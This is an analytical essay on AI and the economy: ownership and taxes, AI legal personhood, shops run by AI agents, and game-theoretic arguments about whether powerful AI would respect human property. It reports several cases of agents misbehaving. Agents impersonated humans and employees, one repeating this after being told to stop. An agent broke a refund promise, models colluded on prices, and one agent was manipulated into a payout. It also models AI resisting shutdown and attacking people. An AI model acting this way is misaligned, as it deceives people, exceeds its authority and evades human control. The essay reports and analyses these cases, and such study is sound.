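In *AI and the Human Condition*, published on Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that none of this would matter much. If robots can do every job, everyone can have food, clothes and any service they like, whoever owns the robots. He thinks Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy. The table partly supports him, since the impatient majority are 117 times as rich after fifty years. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and multiplying their wealth by 117 would not help them. Even if robots could feed everyone, people who don't own them would depend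 on the owners choosing to feed them or a government forcing the owners to.

Thompson's other objection is harder to reconcile with the ownership view. He finds it odd that AI with such fantastic abilities would still obey human owners under 2025 property law. He thinks it more likely that people will lose control of the AI, or that ideas about property will change a great deal.

### Whether buyers will still want people

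Owners could also keep paying other people because they like human service. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, sets out this case in *What will be scarce?* He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having provided them. The sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists, waiters and musicians.

As machines took over farming, people bought all the food they wanted and spent the rest of their money elsewhere. Imas draws on a study by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes account for over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. If AI makes factory goods nearly free, people become richer and should shift their spending again, this time towards services provided by other people. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making,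 then reversed course and hired more baristas per shop after deciding that customers valued the hospitality.

Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. When only one copy existed instead of many, bids rose by 44 per cent for a human-made print but by only 21 per cent for an AI-made one. This suggests that buyers regard anything AI makes as reproducible, even when it is not. The experiment does not show how much of their income people would spend on human work if machines did everything else well.

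Imas's evidence from household budgets has a similar gap. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the multiple is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Those services employ many people today partly because machines cannot yet do the work. The budgets don't show whether rich families want to be served by a person or only want the service itself. Imas admits that nobody has the data to settle this. He would like surveys that ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without human workers, and he does not claim that labour's overall share of income will be maintained.

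Trammell has worked out how strong the effect could be. In his essay for Forethought, a consumer's satisfaction follows this formula:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so the consumer has no special preference for human work. K can grow, but L cannot, because there is at most one worker per person. With L fixed at 1, the consumer spends 9 per cent of income on human work when K is 1, about half when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then, more machine-made goods would add almost no satisfaction, so their price has collapsed.

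Trammell shows that this is possible but argues that it probably won't happen. In the interview he imagined an economist in Mongolia around 1400 who asks what people will buy once machines can do much more. The economist might expect people to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and horse transport and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of output, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6 per cent.

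He adds that services performed by people take time to enjoy. Someone with plenty of excellent machine-made entertainment might skip a merely good concert even if the ticket were free. People could also spend the money on other things that might stay scarce, such as beaches, patented products or restricted road lanes. Nations and companies might spend without limit on armies, lawyers and marketing, where the aim is to have more than a rival.

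Imas's argument is probably strongest for jobs where people want a human to be responsible, or to care, since inventing new products does not obviously weaken that wish. Trammell's historical point seems stronger on shares of total income. Both could be right if many people work in jobs that together make up a small part of the economy.

### If machines or accumulators do the spending

The argument for human service assumes that the customers are human. In the interview, Patel raised this problem with Imas and Trammell. People pay one another for coffee and lessons, but they also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money keeps going to the machine economy. The machine economy has no use for human baristas, so the money does not return to people that way.

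How much people earn by serving one another depends on what they own. Imagine that people receive 5 a year from shares in automated firms, spend four-fifths of their income on one another and spend the rest on machine-made goods. What a customer pays a barista becomes a tutor's fee when the barista takes a lesson, so total human income comes to 25, of which 20 is wages. The 5 spent on machine-made goods goes back to the automated firms. If income from shares falls to 1, total human income falls to 5 and wages to 4, even though nobody's tastes have changed. In a world economy of 400, labour's share would drop from 5 to 1 per cent. With no shares and no government payments, people could not buy food from the machine economy, however much they valued one another's services.

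So demand for human service multiplies the income that people get from ownership, but cannot replace it. If AI systems came to own capital themselves, that income would shrink further. Imas said he had "absolutely no prior" that an autonomous AI with its own welfare would prefer to deal with humans. One reader of *Capital in the 22nd Century* raised Millidge's objection that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, will probably end up with the capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false or even absurd.

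Human owners could produce much the same result. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres, instead of taking it as dividends and spending it. Trammell reasons that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save more than others and eventually own most of it. The economy will then produce what they want, and labour's share of income will depend on how much human work they buy. Their motive hardly matters, because a philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would have as much use for another robot as an empire-builder would.

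Imas replied that most people accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. He also expected lower returns to make the rich spend more. He granted that someone who values accumulation for its own sake would behave as Trammell says. So far, death and careless heirs have dispersed the fortunes of such people. Trammell's prediction therefore depends on whether anything will continue to disperse them, and a government could do so deliberately with a tax.

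### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They acknowledge that it would have serious drawbacks. When machines drive growth, anything that discourages saving slows growth permanently, which is not true today. Investors could also move their capital abroad faster. If one of two countries raises its tax and an investor puts all new money into the other, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first within about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but within a year at 100 per cent. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

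They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. A tax on land and natural resources could not replace these taxes, because it cannot raise more than the roughly 5 per cent of income that those resources earn. They also suggest requiring the very rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year.

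Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt the workers it is meant to help. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax on the return means a machine must earn 5 per cent before tax. Firms stop buying machines that earn less, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. In his model, wages eventually fall by at least as much as the tax raises, so giving workers the proceeds would not leave them better off. An agreement between countries to tax capital would not help, since savers can avoid the tax by saving less.

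This is a serious objection to a tax imposed while most people still live on wages and use machines to earn them. It weakens as wages become a small part of income, as in the world Trammell and Patel have in mind. A government that waited until then would spare wages, but the owners would be far richer and better able to block the tax than they are now.

In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy driven entirely by capital. The tax would guarantee people an income, but it would not stop the largest fortunes from growing fastest where large investors earn higher returns.

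### Spreading ownership and taxing the use of AI

Imas worries about people who depend on a government cheque, because the next government can cancel it. He thinks universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares as their own property, is safer. Trammell's version would use a broad tax to buy shares on the open market, without confiscating any particular company. Choosing the shares is difficult, because a portfolio full of Anthropic would be worth little if an unknown robotics company captured the profits. People could also sell their shares and have nothing left, so in their essay Trammell and Patel mention a limit on how fast people may spend such assets.

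The same approach could help countries outside the AI supply chain. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years by giving modern equipment to underused workers, and full automation would end that advantage. Trammell would advise such countries both to buy shares in the world economy and to retrain workers, but to put the shares first. But their governments may have little to invest, and a fund bought today might not include the companies that matter later.

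A tax on the use of AI would not require anyone to predict which companies will succeed. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Lucas Irwin and two co-authors, proposes a token tax. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies bill customers by the number of tokens their models process. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged $1 for some tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the money, so poorer countries would get some revenue from models that run elsewhere.

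Companies could under-report their token use, since outsiders can't see how many tokens a model generates internally. Irwin and his co-authors would require the cloud companies that supply the computing power to check the count from outside. If that failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system directly. Rates would vary because the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others. Irwin and his co-authors leave for further research the problem of firms that run their own models on their own machines and so buy no tokens from anyone.

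The tax would raise little at first. Ten per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual sales of $131 billion is about $13 billion, or $1.60 for each person in the world. The tax would actually raise much less because it exempts sales to businesses. Irwin and his co-authors want that exemption so as not to discourage investment in AI. But it means a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay nothing, even though Irwin and his co-authors also object that tax systems favour machines over workers. Taxing business use would fix this but slow adoption.

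The proposal applies only while people still do most of the consuming. If machine-run mines, chip factories and power companies sold mostly to one another, almost all their purchases would be exempt from the tax. Governments would then have to tax the owners, or the machines themselves if the law let them own property.

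## Whether an AI system can own money, run a business or sign a contract

Governments could tax machines directly only if machines could legally own something, and as of late 2026 they cannot in the United States, the European Union or Singapore. AI agents already place orders, hire staff and spend money, but the law treats these as acts of the person or company behind the agent.

### Who owns the earnings and answers for the contracts

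According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI systems are not legal persons under American law, though the law has not settled whether they count as products, services or something else. If a bookkeeping agent earns $500, the money belongs to whoever has the contract with the customer, usually the company that runs the agent.

That company is also responsible for what the agent signs. Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal law passed in 2000, a court may not reject a contract merely because a computer program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person read the terms. If a firm's purchasing agent orders 3,000 pairs of gloves when the firm needs 30, the seller can generally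 hold the firm to the order. The firm cannot make the agent pay, because the agent is not a party to the contract and has no money.

Singapore's courts have dealt with a harder case, in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The trades happened in 2017 because of a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, which then cancelled them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with the seller, a trading firm called B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test works for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it would be much less useful for a modern AI agent, whose makers may never have thought about the kind of deal it struck.

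EU law doesn't treat AI systems as legal persons either. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed this, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed the idea. Member states set most contract law themselves. Germany's highest civil court held in 2012, in a dispute over an airline's automated booking system, that the company using a computer, not the computer itself, makes the declaration needed to form a contract. An EU directive that member states must apply from December 2026 treats software as a product, which makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects.

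### State laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability under the law to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Four American states have passed laws that deny it to AI systems.

Idaho was the first US state to bar AI systems from legal personhood. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The governor signed the law on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July (BillTrack50, 2022), months before ChatGPT's release. The debate at the time was mostly about the environment and animal rights, and AI received little attention.

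North Dakota followed in 2023, when the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* took AI, animals and inanimate objects out of the state's general definition of a "person". Since 1 May 2024, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has barred governmental entities in Utah from granting or recognising the legal personhood of AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. Tennessee's law dates from 28 April 2026 and, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, excludes any AI, algorithm, software program, computer hardware or "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person".

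Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which reports the vote, argues that such laws close the question permanently. That seems too strong, because a later legislature can repeal them, though repeal can be difficult.

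The newer bills are longer and specific to AI. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare them "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law. The bill most relevant to the gradual path is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–26 session. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to land, patents, financial accounts or digital assets. An AI system also could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or bear liability in its own right.

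The Ohio bill would also give everything an AI system earned or managed to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If a restaurant rents an agent that a software firm built on another company's model, all three could claim the $10,000 it made on a side job. Courts would need some way to choose among them.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no such rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through case law. It adds that the enacted laws do not settle whether AI agents, which are not legal persons, can run a corporation, which already is one. Ohio's bill would settle that question for appointments under Ohio law, but companies can generally choose which state's rules govern their management.

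### How an AI system could control assets anyway

Law professors have been discussing companies without people for over a decade. In a version proposed by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its founding agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company then has no human members but can still own property and sign contracts.

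Several rules make it hard for an AI system to run a company with no people in it. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern suggested avoiding this with two companies that own each other, but the idea seems to have rarely been tried. Corporations are harder still, because Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. Banks are the more practical obstacle. Their "know your customer" rules tie accounts and payments to identifiable people, so a company without any would struggle to open an account.

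In a trust, a trustee holds assets for a beneficiary. An AI system can be neither, because both roles normally require a legal person. But some states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a beneficiary, and the person who sets one up could tell a human trustee to spend the money as a particular AI system recommends. The trustee would still legally own the assets and could refuse an unlawful or absurd instruction. A court could also replace the trustee or end the trust.

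The easiest way for an AI system to run a business is for a person to sign its contracts. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that when the start-up Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, the company's founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs also employs the staff and guarantees their pay. This arrangement is legal, but it gives the agent no property, because the signer owns whatever the agent buys and can take it away at any time.

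A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet without a person signing for it, because any person or program with the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money. The best-known attempt to give an AI system its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the researcher Andy Ayrey. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers then sent it a joke cryptocurrency that was worth millions of dollars on paper. But Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so the chatbot could not spend the money without him.

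An agent that did control its key could still lose its money or be stopped from spending it. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of cryptocurrency and orders never to pay it out, then charged the public to send it messages. After several hundred messages, one player persuaded it to transfer about $47,000. Thieves would try the same on any agent known to have money. Whoever runs the agent's computer can also switch it off. The companies that issue digital dollars can freeze those held at a particular address, although nobody can freeze bitcoin this way.

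### Payment systems for agents

Payment companies have built systems that let AI agents buy things, and most of these make it easier to prove that a person authorised a purchase. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard began offering cards for agents, which let a customer give an agent a stand-in card number that works only within set limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, adds signed records of what the user authorised, so that a shop can tell whether the customer wanted a purchase. In both systems, the agent spends the customer's money.

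The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took a different approach with x402, which it launched in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The website sends back a price instead of the forecast.
3. The agent's wallet pays, often a fraction of a cent in digital dollars.
4. The website checks the payment and delivers the forecast.

Paying through x402 doesn't require a bank account or a name, so an AI agent with money could use it to buy its own data and computing. Usually, though, a company has put the money in the agent's wallet and can take it back out.

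The volume of such payments is hard to establish. Anyone can count transfers on a public blockchain, but the count does not show who made them. One person with two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth a million times, which looks like a million dollars of trade. A sound figure would have to exclude such transfers and speculation in tokens, and separate agents that spend a customer's money from agents that keep their own money.

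### Shops and cafés run by agents

An agent must make a profit to keep running on its own earnings. Andon Labs has run most of the public tests of whether agents can do this, and its agents have mostly lost money.

In an early test, an AI agent ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent lost money at first, gave staff steep discounts when they pressed for them, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a later test at the Wall Street Journal, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 to start. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business failed.

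The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles and snacks. An agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, received $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Luna told Sherwood News that people at Andon Labs still approve major decisions, such as large purchases and changes to opening hours.

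After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent, at $7,500 a month, accounts for about $30,000 of that. But the agent also approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and offered an employee an advance through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson took the results as proof that businesses should not give AI full control. The shop was still losing money in September, judging by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

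Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000 and put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports sales of $5,700 in roughly the first month, against more than $16,000 of spending, some of it on setup. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, perhaps because records of earlier orders no longer fitted within the amount of text it could process at once.

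The agent arranged electricity, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, all of which a person without legal standing would find difficult. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, apparently to get a faster answer. After being told to stop, it did the same under a colleague's name. An agent that can't get a human signature it needs might therefore forge one.

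All these tests are small, and Andon Labs designed them to expose failures, not to earn money. Customers knew that an AI was in charge, and some came to trick it. The results show that agents of 2025 and early 2026 could not reliably run a small shop, but they are weak evidence about work that involves no physical goods, such as writing software.

Simulations allow a cleaner comparison between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude's methods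 included promising a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then not paying it.

In the latest published contest, from August 2026, three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would be competing, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. These balances are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the rivals were different. They are also small, since the balance from a whole simulated year would pay Andon Market's rent for about six weeks.

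### Companies designed for AI agents

Under today's law, the company that sends out an agent owns its earnings and answers for its mistakes. That rule is harder to apply when many agents from several companies work together. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with an invented case in which a man lets an AI system speed up his home internet. The system makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and one of the agents in the chain connects to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell whose agent did it.

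Arbel and colleagues want a legal way to connect each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, which they call thin identity. They also want a legal way to tell one agent from another, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

Their solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that can own property, make contracts and go to court. Identifiable people must own it, but AI systems run it. Each A-corp has a digital certificate, and an AI system's actions count as the company's only with that certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can then give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $200 on cloud storage.

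The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need, so its AI manager would have a reason to keep out agents with different aims, which might waste or steal those resources. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, so that fines could deter them even if none of the AI systems cared about the law. They do not expect enough companies to adopt the scheme voluntarily, and they discuss legal mandates. Whether owning property would make much stronger AI systems safer is a separate dispute.

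The proposal would make it much easier for AI systems to accumulate wealth. AI Frontiers lists this among the risks of giving AI legal rights, though it notes that a powerful enough system might accumulate wealth without them. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by pointing to the political powers that people would keep, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those powers to weaken.

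In principle, human ownership is a better safeguard, because the wealth would legally belong to people. But competition, which is supposed to make A-corps orderly, could weaken it. Suppose two A-corps each earn 20 per cent a year on their assets, and one pays half of its earnings to its owners while the other pays nothing. After 20 years the first would have grown about sevenfold and the second about 38-fold. Competition would favour managers that kept the money, so the safeguard depends largely on whether owners could force a payout or take back the certificate. If they could do neither, the AI managers would in practice own the A-corp's income.

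### Markets full of agents

An economy could reach much the same result without any change in the law. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than is needed to replace them. If buyers cannot perfectly tell them apart from other machines, the mutants multiply until machines produce only for machines and human consumption falls to zero.

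Suppose that one machine in a thousand is a mutant, that each ordinary machine makes one replacement before it wears out, and that each mutant makes 1.1. Mutants would be half of all machines after about 72 generations, and if a generation lasted a year, most people would not notice for decades. The machines would never legally own anything, but they would keep their earnings in the sense that matters for the gradual path, because their output would go into making more machines and not to people. This could happen only if buyers couldn't tell mutants from ordinary machines, so good inspection could prevent it.

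Hadfield and Koh also describe a milder way agents could shift spending away from what people want. A shopping agent can only approximate its owner's tastes, just as no contract covers every case. These errors cancel out if they are random and each buyer is small. But if millions of people use agents that all favour the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting buyers' tastes.

Sellers' agents may distort prices too. Experiments have found that independent pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is some evidence that this happened at German petrol stations after 2017. Models in the vending machine contest also made a deal to keep prices high, though one of them broke it. Hadfield and Koh warn that economists know too little about how AI agents behave to assume they will act like people or like the rational buyers in textbooks.

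### How much owned income exists

No AI system legally owns any income in the jurisdictions described here. The $100,000 at Andon Market, the café's budget and the kiosk's $1,000 always belonged to people or companies. In practice, AI systems hold only the money in wallets that an agent can use and no person can. Nobody has a reliable count of those wallets, but the amount in them is very probably tiny. Even if a million agents each kept $1,000 a year, the total would be $1 billion, less than a thousandth of one per cent of world output.

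AI systems can direct income without owning it. Luna spent tens of thousands of dollars that it did not own, and companies are building payment systems to let customers' agents spend money for them. The income that AI systems direct can grow quickly without any new law, because a firm benefits directly and can take back control whenever it likes, at least while it still has staff who can run the business.

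A single state that accepted companies without human members might be enough for AI systems to legally own more income, since companies from elsewhere could register there. The bans passed so far might not stop this, because they deny personhood to the software but not to a company set up around it. A-corps would have a smaller effect as long as their human owners could collect the profits.

In practice, agents would first have to earn more than they cost, and no public experiment with agent-run shops has yet shown one doing so. An agent that managed this and could pay for its servers with digital money would still need someone willing to sell it computing power without asking who the customer was.

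## Whether much stronger AI systems would respect human property

Hanson and Barnett expect AI systems to obey the law because trade is usually more profitable than theft. That is plausible for systems the police could catch, but much less obvious for systems that could defeat the police. Several writers have tried to work out what the stronger side would lose by robbing the weaker one.

### Why both sides might attack

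The law today treats an AI system as its owner's property, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, Virginia Law Review, 2026) argues that this makes violence likely. The article is about AI systems of moderate power, which are roughly as capable as people and have goals that partly differ from their owners'. An owner would want to switch off or retrain such a system, because a replacement that shared more of the owner's goals would be worth more. The system would want to prevent this. Since the police and the army would side with the owner, the system would have a reason to disable them too.

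Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI systems, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the systems down or retraining them. Either side would try to make its victory permanent, since a partly defeated opponent could strike back. The points in the table show how well each side does.

| | People attack | People ignore AI systems |
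| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems ignore people | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AI systems do better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

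Only the order of the numbers matters, and it assumes that fighting destroys wealth and that whoever strikes first has a large advantage. The second assumption is more doubtful. If the victim could always hit back hard, as nuclear powers can, an unprovoked attack might be worth less than 3,000, and then neither side would want to attack an opponent it expected to stay peaceful.

Threats would not help, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would be enough. Under such a right, people could still make the systems work for them but would have to treat them better, which amounts to giving them some points. The systems would obey only if they received more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. People would have to keep more than 3,000, because otherwise they would do better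 to leave the systems alone, and the systems would then attack. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to people, a transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer does, because the amount would have to be above 1,000 and below 999.

### Replacing one war with many small deals

A peace treaty between humans and AI systems would not be credible, because a side that broke it and won the war would leave no court to punish it. But courts can enforce small bargains, so Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage. A system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and either side would have to pay compensation if it cheated.

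In their model, each completed deal earns each side 3 points, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001 points, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

This makes peace look safer than it is. The model gives an attacker 5,000 points in total no matter when it attacks, as though it lost everything it had earned until then. A real attacker would keep its earlier earnings, so only future trade can hold it back:

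peace pays if gain per deal × deals still to come > gain from attacking now

An AI system that had already made 10,000 deals but expected only 500 more would give up 1,500 points by attacking and gain 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience, which they say would generally just raise the number of deals required. But if each side valued every deal 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000 points, and no number of deals would be enough to keep the peace. If the two sides made a deal every day, they would have to be very impatient for this to happen, discounting next year's gains by about 20 per cent. If they made a deal every month, a discount of 0.7 per cent a year would be enough.

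Peace would still require trust, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and none by waiting. The two sides need less trust when they expect more trade.

| Deals each side expects | Points from trading | How sure each must be that the other won't attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

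Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would then be giving up profit they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

A harder problem is that people may run out of things to sell. AI systems might trade for land and minerals, but only until they had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace would then depend on AI systems wanting human labour. They think comparative advantage could sustain that demand for a long time if the systems were short of something people don't need, such as advanced chips. If energy were the scarce input, they expect that AI systems would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

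They also accept that rights would make no difference to a system that could win with almost no harm to itself. Rights might help a moderately strong system become that powerful by letting it buy computing power, weapons and political influence. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and would refuse them a right to privacy or to unlimited copying. They suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked, which would harm the AI systems more than people. These safeguards would be easiest to enforce while AI systems were still fairly weak.

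### What each side could expect from a war

Trade is one reason for peace, and the cost of fighting is another. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent on average from a war, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

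The same calculation works for unequal opponents:

| AI systems' chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI systems' expected share from war | People's expected share from war | Peaceful shares for people that both sides prefer to war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 1% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1–2% |

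There is always a peaceful division of property that both sides prefer to war, but people's share of it shrinks to almost nothing as AI systems become stronger and lose less by fighting. So even if war is worse than trade for both sides, people could still lose nearly everything they own by giving in to demands they are too weak to refuse.

The shift in power is also dangerous in itself, because it can give people a reason to attack early. If AI systems had only a 10 per cent chance of winning today, people could expect 72 per cent of resources from a war now. If the AI systems' chance later rose to 90 per cent, people could hope for at most 28 per cent in peace. People would therefore do better to attack now unless waiting made the economy more than about 2.6 times as large, which would take a little under six years at 18 per cent annual growth. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids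 this danger because it makes both sides richer, but it does so only if wealth grows faster than people's bargaining power shrinks.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in most of these cases each side could hurt the other, so they are weak evidence about how AI systems would treat people who could not hurt them. Trade does not guarantee peace between equals either, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

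### The fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, partly because millions of copies with the same goals might act as one. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi hopes that AI systems would respect human property because many of them would own property and not trust each other. His argument does not depend on them wanting human labour, or even trading with people.

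Assadi's example is Alaska, where the total wealth apart from federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. They leave Alaska alone partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that no owner in the other states would feel safe after such a seizure. People who fear robbery stop investing, so even the robbers would find less to buy. He points to the Bolsheviks, who seized industry and crops without payment between 1918 and 1921, saw production collapse, and within a few years retreated from abolishing private property.

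On this argument, AI systems that owned property would leave people's property alone to protect their own. Like Barnett, Assadi thinks this would hold even for a system that wanted only paperclips, because a revolution would put its savings at risk. Systems without property would have nothing to protect, so he wants the law to let them own things. Companies would then have to train AI systems that chose to pay back the cost of their training, which he thinks would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. But a system that handed over nearly all its wages would own very little, so it would have little to lose if property rights broke down.

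The fear of being robbed next deters firms from robbing people only if someone punishes the robber. Suppose 100 AI firms own 99 per cent of all wealth and people own the remaining 1 per cent. If robbing people frightened every firm into spending 2 per cent of its wealth on protection, together the firms would lose about twice what people owned. But a firm that robbed people alone would double its own wealth and lose only 2 per cent. The other 99 would have to stop it, and they would have a reason to, since a firm that had just doubled in size might rob them next. Alaska hardly faces this problem, because no state could rob it without the agreement of many others.

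### An acquisitive AI that trades, taxes or steals

Both of these arguments assume that AI systems have legal rights. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare or the law. It wants something that people own and produce, such as zinc, and it chooses the cheapest way to get it. Thompson works through a series of cases in which people's position becomes progressively weaker.

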